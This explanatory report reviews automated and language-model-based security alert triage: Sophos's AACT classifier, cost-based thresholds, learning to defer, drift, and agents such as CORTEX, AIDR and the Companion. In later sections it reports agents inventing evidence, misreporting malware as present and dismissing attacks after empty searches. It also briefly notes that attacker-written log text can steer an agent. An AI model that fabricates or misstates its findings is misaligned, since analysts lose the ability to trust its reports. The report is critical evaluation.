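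When there are no recent decisions to count, AACT sets the rate to zero, which is also the rate for a type of alert that analysts always dismiss. The other features may distinguish the two cases, but Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical estimate would be more principled than zero.

The model is a gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It was trained on 474,034 alerts, each labelled by whether an analyst had placed it in an investigation, which Sophos then sends to the customer. Analysts had investigated 34% of these alerts. AACT therefore predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, which may differ from whether an attack took place.

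With a cut-off of 50%, the model found 78% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. That cut-off would be a poor choice for closing alerts automatically, because it would close the other 22%. A lower cut-off removed 34% of alerts from the queue and missed 1.5% of the alerts that analysts had investigated.

#### Results in live use

In live use, AACT closes alerts below the cut-off and sends the rest to analysts with a score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61%. Turcotte and colleagues estimate a miss rate of 1.36%, based on a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but that they sent to people instead. If analysts would have investigated the same share of live alerts as in the full six-month dataset (about 13%), that rate means roughly 5,700 alerts were wrongly closed. The researchers estimate under one wrongly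 closed alert per customer per week.

In all but two cases, the same security event also produced alerts that AACT did pass on, so the damage was probably much smaller than 5,700 missed alerts would suggest. But this count includes only mistakes that somebody found, through the sample or a later report. Sophos's experts accepted the miss rate partly because overloaded analysts also make mistakes, although the study did not measure how many alerts those analysts would have missed without AACT.

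On a public dataset of simulated attacks, Turcotte and colleagues report that AACT missed 9% of malicious alerts and DeepCASE missed 33%. They counted an alert as missed if DeepCASE could not classify it, although it is designed to pass such alerts to an analyst. Without these alerts, DeepCASE missed about 7%. A simple rule based on how often each type of alert had been malicious missed 12% while closing as many alerts as AACT, so this dataset is a weak test of more complicated methods.

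### How likely must an attack be?

Sophos chose its cut-off by deciding what miss rate it could accept. A SOC can also derive one from costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, C_investigate the cost of investigating a harmless alert and C_miss the cost of closing a real one. The expected cost of needless work if an analyst investigates is (1 − *p*) × C_investigate. The expected cost of closing the alert is *p* × C_miss. Investigating is the better choice when

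*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_investigate,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_investigate / (C_investigate + C_miss).

If a wasted investigation costs $50 and a missed threat costs $50,000, an alert is worth investigating when the chance that it is real exceeds 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%. An alert with a 99.8% chance of being harmless is therefore still worth investigating. A cut-off of 50% would make sense only if a missed threat cost no more than a wasted investigation.

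This calculation includes the importance of an asset in C_miss. For a server whose compromise would cost $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.001%. This avoids the points system's problem of adding likelihood and harm together.

The formula assumes that an investigation always finds the attack. If analysts recognise only 80% of the real attacks they examine, the threshold rises to about 0.125%. The formula also assumes that closing one alert means missing the whole attack. In the database break-in at NCSA, closing one of the 1,101 alerts would have done very little harm if an analyst had read another. The $50 cost of investigating an alert is also uncertain. At Sophos, about 90% of alerts received a label between 1 and 16 minutes after they appeared, which suggests that routine alerts cost less.

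#### Scores that match real probabilities

The formula needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 1% of alerts scored at 1% should turn out to be real. Many classifiers produce scores that are systematically too high or too low. Calibration compares past scores with what happened and adjusts new scores to match.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested calibrated scores with the cost formula on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic. They treated each network connection as an alert and assumed that a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. They compared this method with two fixed cut-offs on uncalibrated scores.

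| Classifier | Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50%, uncalibrated | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50%, uncalibrated | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70%, uncalibrated | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
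| Random forest | 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost fell to about a sixth of the baseline with a 50% cut-off for logistic regression, and to about a fifteenth for the random forest. This large gain doesn't show that calibration was responsible, because the experiment also lowered the cut-off to 9.1%. The system also had a safety rule that escalated uncertain alerts, with probabilities from 45% to 55%. The rule could not have changed any decision, because these alerts were already above the lower cut-off.

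Chowdhury and Tanvir had no human participants. They assumed that analysts who saw uncalibrated scores would escalate only those above 70%, and they have not yet run their planned 40-person study. The 9.1% threshold is also far above 0.1%, where calibration is much harder to check. A SOC would need about 10,000 labelled alerts scored at 0.1% to expect ten real attacks among them.

### What happens when there are too few analysts?

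The formula gives the cut-off for a SOC that can investigate every alert worth the cost of investigating. Suppose the SOC from the earlier example, which gets 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, has a well-calibrated model and takes 30 minutes for each investigation.

| Probability that an alert is real | Alerts per day | Real alerts among them | Eight-hour shifts needed to read down to this row |
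|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | 77.5 |
| 0.002% | 98,760 | 2 | 6,250 |

At a threshold of 0.1%, analysts should read the alerts in the first three rows, which include eight of the ten real ones. If only 15 analysts are on duty, they have to stop after the second row. Each day, this saves $50,000 of investigation but misses two more real alerts, at an expected cost of $100,000. By stopping at 1%, the SOC acts as if a miss cost only $4,950. The higher threshold may be unavoidable that day, but the SOC is closing the extra alerts because it has too few analysts, which doesn't show that they were safe.

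A SOC can also try to handle more alerts in the same analyst hours. Ghadermazi and colleagues filter out some harmless alerts, cluster the rest and assign each cluster to an analyst with suitable skills, such as a Windows specialist. In experiments on data from a working SOC, this left a 60.16% smaller backlog over an eight-hour shift than the SOC's existing approach. A smaller backlog frees time for other alerts, but it doesn't measure how many attacks analysts catch.

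In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) tested three ranking methods on 74,909 alerts labelled by analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company. An isolation forest ranked alerts by how unusual they were, an autoencoder ranked them by how much they differed from past harmless ones, and a reinforcement-learning model learned from rewards which alerts to escalate. To limit wasted work, no more than 10% of the alerts sent to analysts could be harmless. All three methods met this limit on their 32 highest-ranked groups of alerts, with harmless shares of 4.1%, 0.7% and 0%, but they chose almost entirely different groups.

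This limit protects analysts' time but does not limit how many threats they miss. Half of the alerts, 37,205, were real threats, so even a perfect ranking could fit only 13% of them into a queue of 5,000. The isolation forest almost reached that maximum. Nearly all the alerts in its queue would have been real threats, but about 87% of the threats would have gone unread.

The low shares of harmless alerts also call for caution. Ghifiardi and Rachman report that every alert chosen by both the isolation forest and the reinforcement-learning model was a threat. Yet when they gave an analyst the 149 alerts from the groups that both models had chosen, only 39.6% were labelled as threats. When results were counted by individual alert, the reinforcement-learning model did no better than chance, which they attribute to tied scores.

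### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a model to pass on the cases where human judgement is likely to help most. A ranking by probability does not reflect whether a person would judge a particular alert better than the software. The model is trained to minimise the total loss, which *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, defines as the machine's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human loss on the cases it passes on.

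Suppose an analyst has time for one of two alerts, and the model handles the other. On the first, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the analyst 30%, perhaps because few people know the cloud service involved. On the second, the model has a 10% chance and the analyst 2%. A rule that sends the analyst the alert the model is less certain about would pick the first, for an expected 0.4 errors across the two. Learning to defer also considers the analyst's chance of error, so it would pick the second, for an expected 0.22 errors.

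In practice, it is hard to find out how good the analyst is. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a fraud-detection dataset for testing these methods, notes that most of them need every team member's judgement on every training case and often ignore how much work each person can handle. A SOC rarely has several independent judgements on the same alert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), also on fraud detection, adds workload limits and has people judge only cases that a first model has flagged.

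Analysts' reliability also changes during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that most methods assume human reliability is fixed, even though fatigue and bias alter it. The paper's model uses each person's recent results to predict how reliable they will be next. To use it, a SOC would need to know quickly which recent decisions were right, but a missed attack may not come to light for months.

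L2DHF (Learning to Defer with Human Feedback), by Jalalvand and colleagues, applies the idea to security alerts. As Ndichu and colleagues describe it, the system learns from analysts' preferences, selects which alerts to defer to them and stores the alerts they have checked to use in later updates. Jalalvand and colleagues report accuracy gains on critical alerts of 13–16% on one public dataset and 60–67% on another, with 37% fewer deferrals. But they simulated the human feedback, used an unusual measure of accuracy and did not disclose the baselines, so the study doesn't yet show that the method would help real analysts. Ndichu and colleagues place it in their lowest class of evidence.

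### Alerts that never get a human label

If nobody reviews an auto-closed alert, a model that learns from people gets no feedback on whether closing it was right. Suppose a model wrongly closes a new type of alert and the SOC stores each closure as "harmless". At the next retraining, these errors become training data and make the model more likely to classify that type of alert as harmless.

Sophos prevents the direct version of this loop by removing AACT's closures from the training data. However, the remaining alerts are not typical, because analysts had investigated 34% of them, compared with about 13% of all alerts in the six-month dataset. Unless someone corrects for this difference, a model trained on them will tend to overestimate the probability that a new alert needs investigation. AACT could also develop blind spots. If it closed every alert of one type, there would soon be no recent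 human decisions about that type, and its investigation rate would default to zero.

Sophos reduces both problems by giving each alert type an equal share of the sample it sends to people, so common types do not crowd out rare ones. The overall miss rate then needs reweighting, because rare types make up more of the sample than of the closed alerts. Turcotte and colleagues do not report the sample's size or say whether they reweighted it, so the precision of the 1.36% figure is unclear.

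A sample may need to be quite large to be useful. If one in 1,000 closed alerts is real, an analyst who reads 1,000 at random has a 37% chance of finding none. Reading 3,000 reduces this to 5%. AACT closed roughly 10,000 alerts a day, so a large provider could occasionally audit 3,000 of them. But Sophos has about 4,000 alert types, so a sample of that size could not include every type.

Expel, another company that monitors customers' networks, uses two safeguards. Chen, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *How we built this* that its analysts check a random sample of the log-in and account alerts that the model classified as harmless. Separate rules send some alerts to an analyst regardless of the model's classification, when the possible harm is too great. These rules are useful because they don't rely on the model to detect its own mistakes. The company gives no figures for how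 many errors either safeguard catches.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) builds missing feedback into the mathematical problem. Its algorithm receives feedback only on whether the chosen model or person was right, not on how the others would have done. It also allows for people becoming unavailable or less reliable. But someone still has to establish whether the chosen model or person was right, and this usually remains unknown when an alert is closed automatically.

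#### When the human labels are unreliable

AACT missed two security events, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Turcotte and colleagues say that most such labels are corrected before retraining, often after a customer complains, but the wrong labels can distort the investigation rates in the meantime. They suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels on which several people agree.

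Analysts may disagree about which alerts to escalate. Four analysts took part in a side study by Ghifiardi and Rachman, without seeing the model scores or original labels. Three of them judged the same 2,000 unranked alerts and escalated 62%, 17% and 24%. On average, they agreed no more often than expected by chance. With so few analysts, this evidence is only tentative, but a model trained on such decisions would depend heavily on who had been on duty.

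In the telecommunications data, the category the SIEM had already assigned each alert predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The isolation forest had this category among its seven features and scored only 0.713. Perhaps the SIEM's categories were excellent, or perhaps analysts tended to follow them. In the second case, a model that matches the verdicts has partly learned to reproduce the SIEM's output. Ghifiardi and Rachman also recommend checking whether past verdicts influenced the SIEM's rules, because the influence could then run in both directions.

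### Drift over time

Correct labels can also go out of date when the alerts, or what they mean, change after training. This change is called drift. For example, a new program may generate harmless alerts that resemble an old attack, or attackers may start using a tool that only administrators used before.

AACT partly adapts without retraining, because its investigation rates include new decisions within about five minutes. Ndichu and colleagues describe detectors that monitor a model's output and trigger retraining when its statistics change. Detectors that track errors need fresh labels, which are scarce when alerts are closed automatically. Detectors that track scores can run without labels, but the scores may change only because the company has installed new software.

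At an Indonesian government health agency, Ghifiardi and Rachman found that the share of alerts that were real threats fell from 80.5% in November 2025 to 55.5% the following January. Harmless alerts rose from 27% to 49% of those the isolation forest selected. They attribute this to the changing mix of alerts rather than a decline in the model. A security operations centre would still have to recalibrate, since probabilities calibrated in November would have been too high in January.

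Tests can hide drift if they mix old and new alerts at random, because the model then trains on examples from the period it is supposed to predict. Turcotte and colleagues avoided this by always training on older alerts and testing on newer ones.

### How well do test results carry over to a working SOC?

Ndichu and colleagues grade studies by how realistic their tests were. Tier 1 covers real SOC data or live use, tier 2 covers public datasets and detailed simulations, and tier 3 covers limited data or simplified simulations. Only 9 of the 87 core studies are in tier 1. Of the 26 on triage and prioritisation, 2 are in tier 1, 19 in tier 2 and 5 in tier 3. One of the two in tier 1 shares some authors with the survey, and the other is the backlog study by Ghadermazi and colleagues. The count excludes AACT, which Ndichu and colleagues added after closing their search for studies.

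A model trained on real data from one organisation may not work at another. Ghifiardi and Rachman took the isolation forest and autoencoder trained at the telecommunications company and applied them unchanged to 237,783 alerts from the health agency. Both ranked the alerts worse than chance. Real threats made up 61% and 63% of the queues they produced, compared with 66% for a queue chosen at random. The agency's SIEM recorded different fields, so the researchers had to use rough substitutes, such as its credibility rating in place of the direction of traffic. Incompatible data may explain the failure better than the methods do, but a SOC that buys a pretrained model could face the same problem. Ndichu and colleagues found that only one of the 87 core studies tested a method in more than one environment.

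The largest public collection of real alerts in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues is Microsoft's GUIDE. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), which introduced GUIDE, describes 13 million pieces of evidence from one million incidents, with triage labels from customers' analysts. Ndichu and colleagues count about 1.6 million alerts in it and note that part of it covers 6,100 organisations. GUIDE is much closer to the work of a security operations centre than datasets of network traffic are, because those datasets don't include analysts' decisions.

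The GUIDE dataset lacks some of the information that this kind of triage depends on. It does not record how long analysts took or what they looked up, so researchers can't use it to measure time saved. It also omits the importance of each machine and the profile of each user, so they can't fully test risk scoring with it. It covers less than the six months that Ndichu and colleagues consider necessary for studying drift. The labels, which Microsoft calls ground truth, are analysts' verdicts, so a model that reproduces them perfectly would also reproduce the analysts' mistakes.

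## What do language-model agents add to alert triage?

The lookups that GUIDE leaves out take up much of an analyst's time. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked shifts as analysts. On a typical ticket, analysts spent most of their effort copying values by hand from one system to the next, and only a little judging whether the alert was real.

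Language-model agents automate the lookups in alert triage. A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. An agent is software that lets the model run searches, read the results and choose the next search.

### One investigation, step by step

Banstola and colleagues built an agent, the Companion, that follows the same procedure as the university's analysts. One common alert there fires when a computer on campus contacts a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a program on a private network reachable from the internet. An investigation of that alert goes roughly like this:

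1. The agent opens the ticket and reads the time, the outside domain and the rule that fired.
2. It checks threat-intelligence services for reports that the domain is malicious.
3. It searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted the domain at about that time.
4. Devices on campus borrow their addresses temporarily, so it looks up which device held that address at that moment.
5. It finds the device's registered owner, and can search the logs for what else the computer did.
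6. It writes a report with a verdict, a recommended action and the evidence.

The agent can't look up the device until the SIEM has returned an address, so it has to choose each search based on the last result. The searches are read-only, so an investigation that goes wrong wastes time but changes nothing on the network.

A classifier such as Sophos's AACT uses the same features for every alert, so it can't follow an unexpected lead. It explains a score with a short list of features rather than evidence an analyst could paste into a ticket. But producing a score takes little computation, and the same input always gives the same result. A calibrated score can also be used in the cost formula for choosing a cut-off, unlike a report that calls an alert "probably benign".

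On 15 of the tunnel-alert tickets, the Companion's verdict was "uncertain", and analysts closed them as harmless because they knew that students often set up tunnels. Banstola and colleagues attribute the uncertain verdicts to a missing base rate, not to bad reasoning. AACT's investigation rate measures almost exactly that, so a SOC could add it to the agent's lookups.

### CORTEX: dividing the work among agents

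Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that a single model often struggles to interpret logs, find context and reach a verdict in one long investigation. Their system divides the work among several agents, with an orchestrator managing the process. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and picks one or more of seven workflows, such as those for new user accounts or unusual cloud log-ins. For each workflow, an evidence agent queries the relevant systems and applies a fixed test. For impossible travel, for instance, the test is whether one user logged in from two places more than 500 miles apart without enough time to travel between them. A reasoning agent then combines the findings into a report. If any workflow calls for escalation, the alert goes to an analyst.

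*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a similar design, in which different model roles query the logs, assess the evidence and give the verdict.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations recorded in working SOCs, drawn from a collection of several thousand covering more than ten scenarios. They compared it with a single model that saw only the alert and with one that had the same search tools. Four of the seven authors work at Fluency Security, a vendor. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of escalations that were right, and a perfect score is 1. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes, and they largely determine its cost.

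| System | F1 for alerts needing action | Reported false-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no searches | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 s |
| One model with searches | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 s |

The published results don't include a miss rate. With an F1 score of 0.78, the system could have missed anywhere from none to 36% of the alerts that needed action. The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret, because Wei and colleagues define it over "non-actionable" predictions that turned out to be wrong. Taken literally, that definition counts real threats that the system dismissed, which would make the figure closer to a miss rate.

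CORTEX is more accurate than a single model with the same tools, but it uses more than five times as many tokens. At 100,000 alerts a day, it would process about 2.4 billion tokens and need about 176 investigations running at once, day and night. For a SOC of that size, agents make more sense after a lightweight filter or clustering has cut the volume.

### AIDR: shorter reasoning

Models often give better answers if they first write out their reasoning, but this takes time, and few analysts want to read 15 steps per alert. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDR, which writes three to five short points instead.

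To produce training examples, a language model first writes 10 to 15 steps of reasoning about each alert. The software then measures how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds to small changes in each step, and calls this the step's relevance. It aims for a high

information density = total relevance of the steps kept / number of tokens in them.

A step with a relevance of 6 and 12 tokens scores 0.5, so it ranks ahead of one with a relevance of 8 and 40 tokens, which scores 0.2. The software keeps the highest-scoring steps until it reaches a token limit. Zhao and colleagues trained four specialist models, each for a different group of threats, on the shortened reasoning. A model in the cloud picks the specialist, which runs on the organisation's own computers. AIDR does no searching of its own, so it is closer to a classifier that writes down its reasons than to an agent.

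The main test used part of a collection of 100,000 alerts from endpoint software, network monitors, firewalls and cloud services.

| Method | Correct risk level | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without extra training | 67.2% | 3.45 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 82.1% | 1.89 |
| Trained model, no written reasoning | 85.3% | 2.67 |
| Trained model with outside lookups | 87.5% | 3.12 |
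| Trained model, long reasoning | 90.1% | 3.89 |
| AIDR | 94.2% | 2.31 |

AIDR missed 6.5% of the high-risk and critical alerts. It overrated 9.8% of the low-risk ones, compared with 12.5% for long reasoning.

The gain in accuracy probably came from the four specialists rather than the shorter reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the specialists with one general model, accuracy fell to 88.5%, below the model with long reasoning. The shorter reasoning probably mainly saved time, but the size of the saving is unclear because they report 68% fewer tokens in the abstract and 29% fewer in the results. They also list a token count for the decision trees, which generate no text, so that baseline is somewhat suspect.

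Like the pretrained models at the Indonesian health agency, AIDR did much worse on unfamiliar data. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, which it had not been trained on, it missed 31.7% of high-risk cases. After training on 500 examples from that dataset, it missed 19.9%. Zhao and colleagues say the short points improve analysts' confidence, but none of their experiments involved analysts.

### Analysts using GPT-4

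The two best-known studies of people using language models in security work both used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran the study with eSentire, which monitors customers' networks and employed the analysts. The analysts used GPT-4 as a chatbot with no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and they could not give it confidential data.

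Analysts most often asked the model to explain commands (31% of queries), typically with "what does this do?". Another 22% of queries were for help writing or editing text, and 11% were for help with code. Only 4% were for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. The analysts had little opportunity to do otherwise, because the model couldn't look anything up. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right.

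Microsoft measured performance in a randomised trial of its own product, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested 149 novices and then 147 security professionals. Participants worked through simulated incidents involving ransomware and email fraud, half of them with Copilot. They answered questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

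Novices with Copilot scored 9.67 out of 15 on the questions, 35% higher than the 7.15 scored by novices without it. The researchers estimate that novices with Copilot were also 26% faster than those without it would have been at the same accuracy. Professionals were 7% more accurate and 23% faster with Copilot, but they took 26% longer on the questions about how to respond, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

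The largest gains were in the summaries. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 of 15 key facts on average, compared with 5.9 without it. But participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the language model that marked the summaries was not told to look for unsupported claims, so an invented detail would not have lowered the score. Participants also knew whether they had Copilot, a weakness that Ndichu and colleagues point out. Both scenarios were attacks, so the trial did not test the main task in triage, which is telling an attack from a false alarm.

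A later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), came closer to that task. It compared analysts who had Microsoft's agent for sorting suspicious emails with analysts who did not. Verdict accuracy improved by 77%, and analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute. Part of the benefit came from the order of the queue, since analysts will find more phishing per minute if an agent moves likely phishing to the top, even if they judge each email no better than before.

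### Tests of newer models

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts from one public dataset and 34 of 35 from another. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 96 and 31 right. The small model GPT-4o-mini scored only 75% and 51%.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The second dataset had only five real attacks, and GPT-5 and Claude each missed one. In the first, half the alerts were real, and GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 50 harmless ones. At the 95% confidence level, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean up to about 6,000 needless escalations a day in a SOC that receives 100,000 alerts daily.

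A larger test had much worse results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a SIEM. Agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack, and had to find the evidence themselves. The five designs tested all used the same underlying model and ranged from a single pass with a few searches to repeated investigations and self-review. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

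The agents' records help explain why. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine, but the agents often treated it as evidence that the alert was harmless. They also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be checked again.

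Asking the model to check its own work made it less accurate. In one self-review design, the model corrected 16 verdicts but changed 79 that had been right. In another, where it wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 but changed 132 that had been right. Tsegai and colleagues found that these reviews often reinterpreted the same evidence instead of looking for more.

Their own design, AIDA, divides the work among four agents. The first plans the searches and commits to a provisional verdict, the second runs the searches, and the third then challenges the verdict in a separate session. The fourth acts as judge, requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searching. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which works out to about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless ones.

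This result needs confirming on other data, partly because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying the failures on these same alerts. The sample is also easier than it looks, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Software without a language model that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have relied on those rules in advance, since web errors are often harmless on a live network, but the comparison makes the 3.1% less impressive.

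The findings about empty searches and self-review are probably more useful than the miss rates, because they suggest what a SOC should look for in any agent's records.

#### An agent in live use

Banstola and colleagues provide the best evidence from real alerts, although they were evaluating their own agent, the Companion. Between April and July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets of their choice. For most of that period, it used GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that fitted on a computer inside the SOC.

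Analysts valued the Companion agent more for collecting evidence than for judging what it found. They kept at least part of its text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67%. On about a third of tickets, they deleted the action it recommended, often leaving the rest of the report almost unchanged.

The 67% measures agreement rather than accuracy, since analysts had read the draft before they decided. In all seven cases of outright conflict, the Companion called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error and the other six judgement calls. No independent analyst rechecked the 38 tickets that the Companion called harmless, although the replayed attack suggests that wrong dismissals are the bigger danger.

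Three analysts handled 100 of the tickets. Two had median times of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, after earlier estimating that a ticket took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. These times include interruptions, which would hide some of the saving. Banstola and colleagues put the overall saving at 30–50%, but this relies heavily on the analysts' own estimates, which can be wrong. In Microsoft's trial, novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it finished only 5 minutes later.

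### Errors that a score cannot make

A classifier can score an alert wrongly, but a language-model agent can also make up evidence. Once, on a ticket about a tunnel, the Companion named a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The invented name fitted the alert's pattern, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking for its source. The Companion's incorrect tool calls were easier to notice because the tools returned visible errors. Banstola and colleagues also cite a study by Kramer and others, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced inaccuracies.

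From the start, the university's analysts didn't trust search results that the model had typed out, even when the results were correct, and one insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then changed the software to take a screenshot of the relevant page during each lookup. The model could handle only text, so it couldn't have faked an image. The Companion handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. Other changes, including new report layouts, probably contributed to the increase.

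A screenshot can prove that a page exists without showing that it is relevant to the case. The Companion made its one clear error of judgement after a Windows computer contacted a harmless service that reports a user's public internet address. Some password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert included a link to an example of that malware as background. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer, even though it had written in its own draft that no matching program had turned up there. A screenshot of the malware's page would have been genuine but irrelevant. Mistakes like this are harder to spot than a bad score because the report contains real names, real lookups and a plausible story, so a busy analyst may accept it too readily.

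Singh and colleagues note that a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, depending on its settings, so an agent's verdict on an alert can vary. One remedy is to investigate the alert several times and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, a vote of three raises an 80% chance of a correct verdict to 90%, but lowers a 40% chance to 35%. Voting therefore makes verdicts more consistent, including the wrong verdicts on alerts that the agent usually gets wrong. A majority vote was one of the five designs that missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts in the replay.

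Some of the text in logs and emails comes from attackers, who can write it so as to influence the agent's verdict.

### How widely SOCs use them

Reliable adoption figures are scarce. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 practitioners, was exploratory because it was unclear at the time whether or how SOCs were using language models.

The most recent figures come from a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells agents for investigating alerts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents said they used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. That figure covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how many SOCs use language-model agents for triage. The same share used AI for autonomous investigations. The survey also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated,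 a gap that Dropzone's product is meant to fill.

Microsoft announces in an undated brochure, *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, that Security Copilot comes with Microsoft 365 E5, a subscription for large organisations. This could put Microsoft's agents in many SOCs that never chose to buy them, but analysts won't necessarily use them. In the study at eSentire, all 45 analysts tried GPT-4, but 34 used it only lightly, and one person sent about 600 of the queries.

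## When does the system act alone, and when does it wait for approval?

An agent's lookups only read data, but response software can lock accounts, delete files and disconnect computers. A SOC has to decide which of these actions can run immediately while a person supervises (human on the loop) and which must wait for a person's approval (human in the loop). The choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would cause and what an attacker could do during the wait.

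### What a mistaken action costs

| Action | Effect of a mistake | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | No disruption, but a real attacker carries on | Reopen the alert, if anyone finds the mistake |
| Quarantine an email | One person misses a message | Release the email |
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work | Reconnect the laptop |
| Lock an account | One person loses access on every device, and programs that use the account stop | Unlock the account and restart the programs |
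| Delete a system file | The computer may not start | Restore a copy, perhaps by hand |
| Cut off a server | Everyone who relies on the server stops working | Reconnect it and repair any interrupted work |

The table ranks actions by how much a mistake disrupts ordinary work. Closing an alert comes first, as the least disruptive, although a missed attack could eventually do more damage than an outage. The target can also change the order, since locking the only administrator's account could be worse than cutting off a minor server.

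### How playbooks branch on confidence

A playbook can branch according to how likely an attack is. An invented one for suspected password-stealing malware might work like this:

1. Look up the affected machine. If it is a server, ask the duty manager for approval.
2. If it is a laptop and the chance of a real infection is at least 95%, isolate it and then tell an analyst.
3. If the chance is between 50% and 95%, ask an analyst to approve the isolation.
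4. If the chance is lower, put the alert in the ordinary queue.

The playbook also needs a default for when nobody answers the approval request. If it isolates the laptop after 15 minutes without a reply, in practice it acts alone at night. If it does nothing, the attacker may have until morning to keep working.

SentinelOne, a security vendor, criticises playbooks as fixed decision trees that fail when events don't go as expected. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* describes the company's alternative, in which an AI agent chooses the next step based on what its investigation found. Customers decide which steps the agent can execute and where it must stop for approval. A SOC can read every branch of a fixed playbook before switching it on, an advantage that SentinelOne, which is selling the replacement, leaves out of its announcement.

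### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, has a built-in response function called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft's documentation says that it does not act on a single suspicious sign. It combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. The main actions are:

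- **Contain a device.** Defender blocks traffic to and from the device. An unsigned blog post, trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), explains that the organisation's other computers do the blocking, so this works even if the suspect device doesn't run Defender.
- **Isolate a device.** The compromised computer cuts itself off from almost everything except security services. Microsoft introduced the automatic version as a preview in May 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, it is meant for end-user workstations.
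- **Contain a user.** Computers running Defender restrict connections from the account, which otherwise stays enabled.
- **Disable a user.** Defender suspends the account itself.

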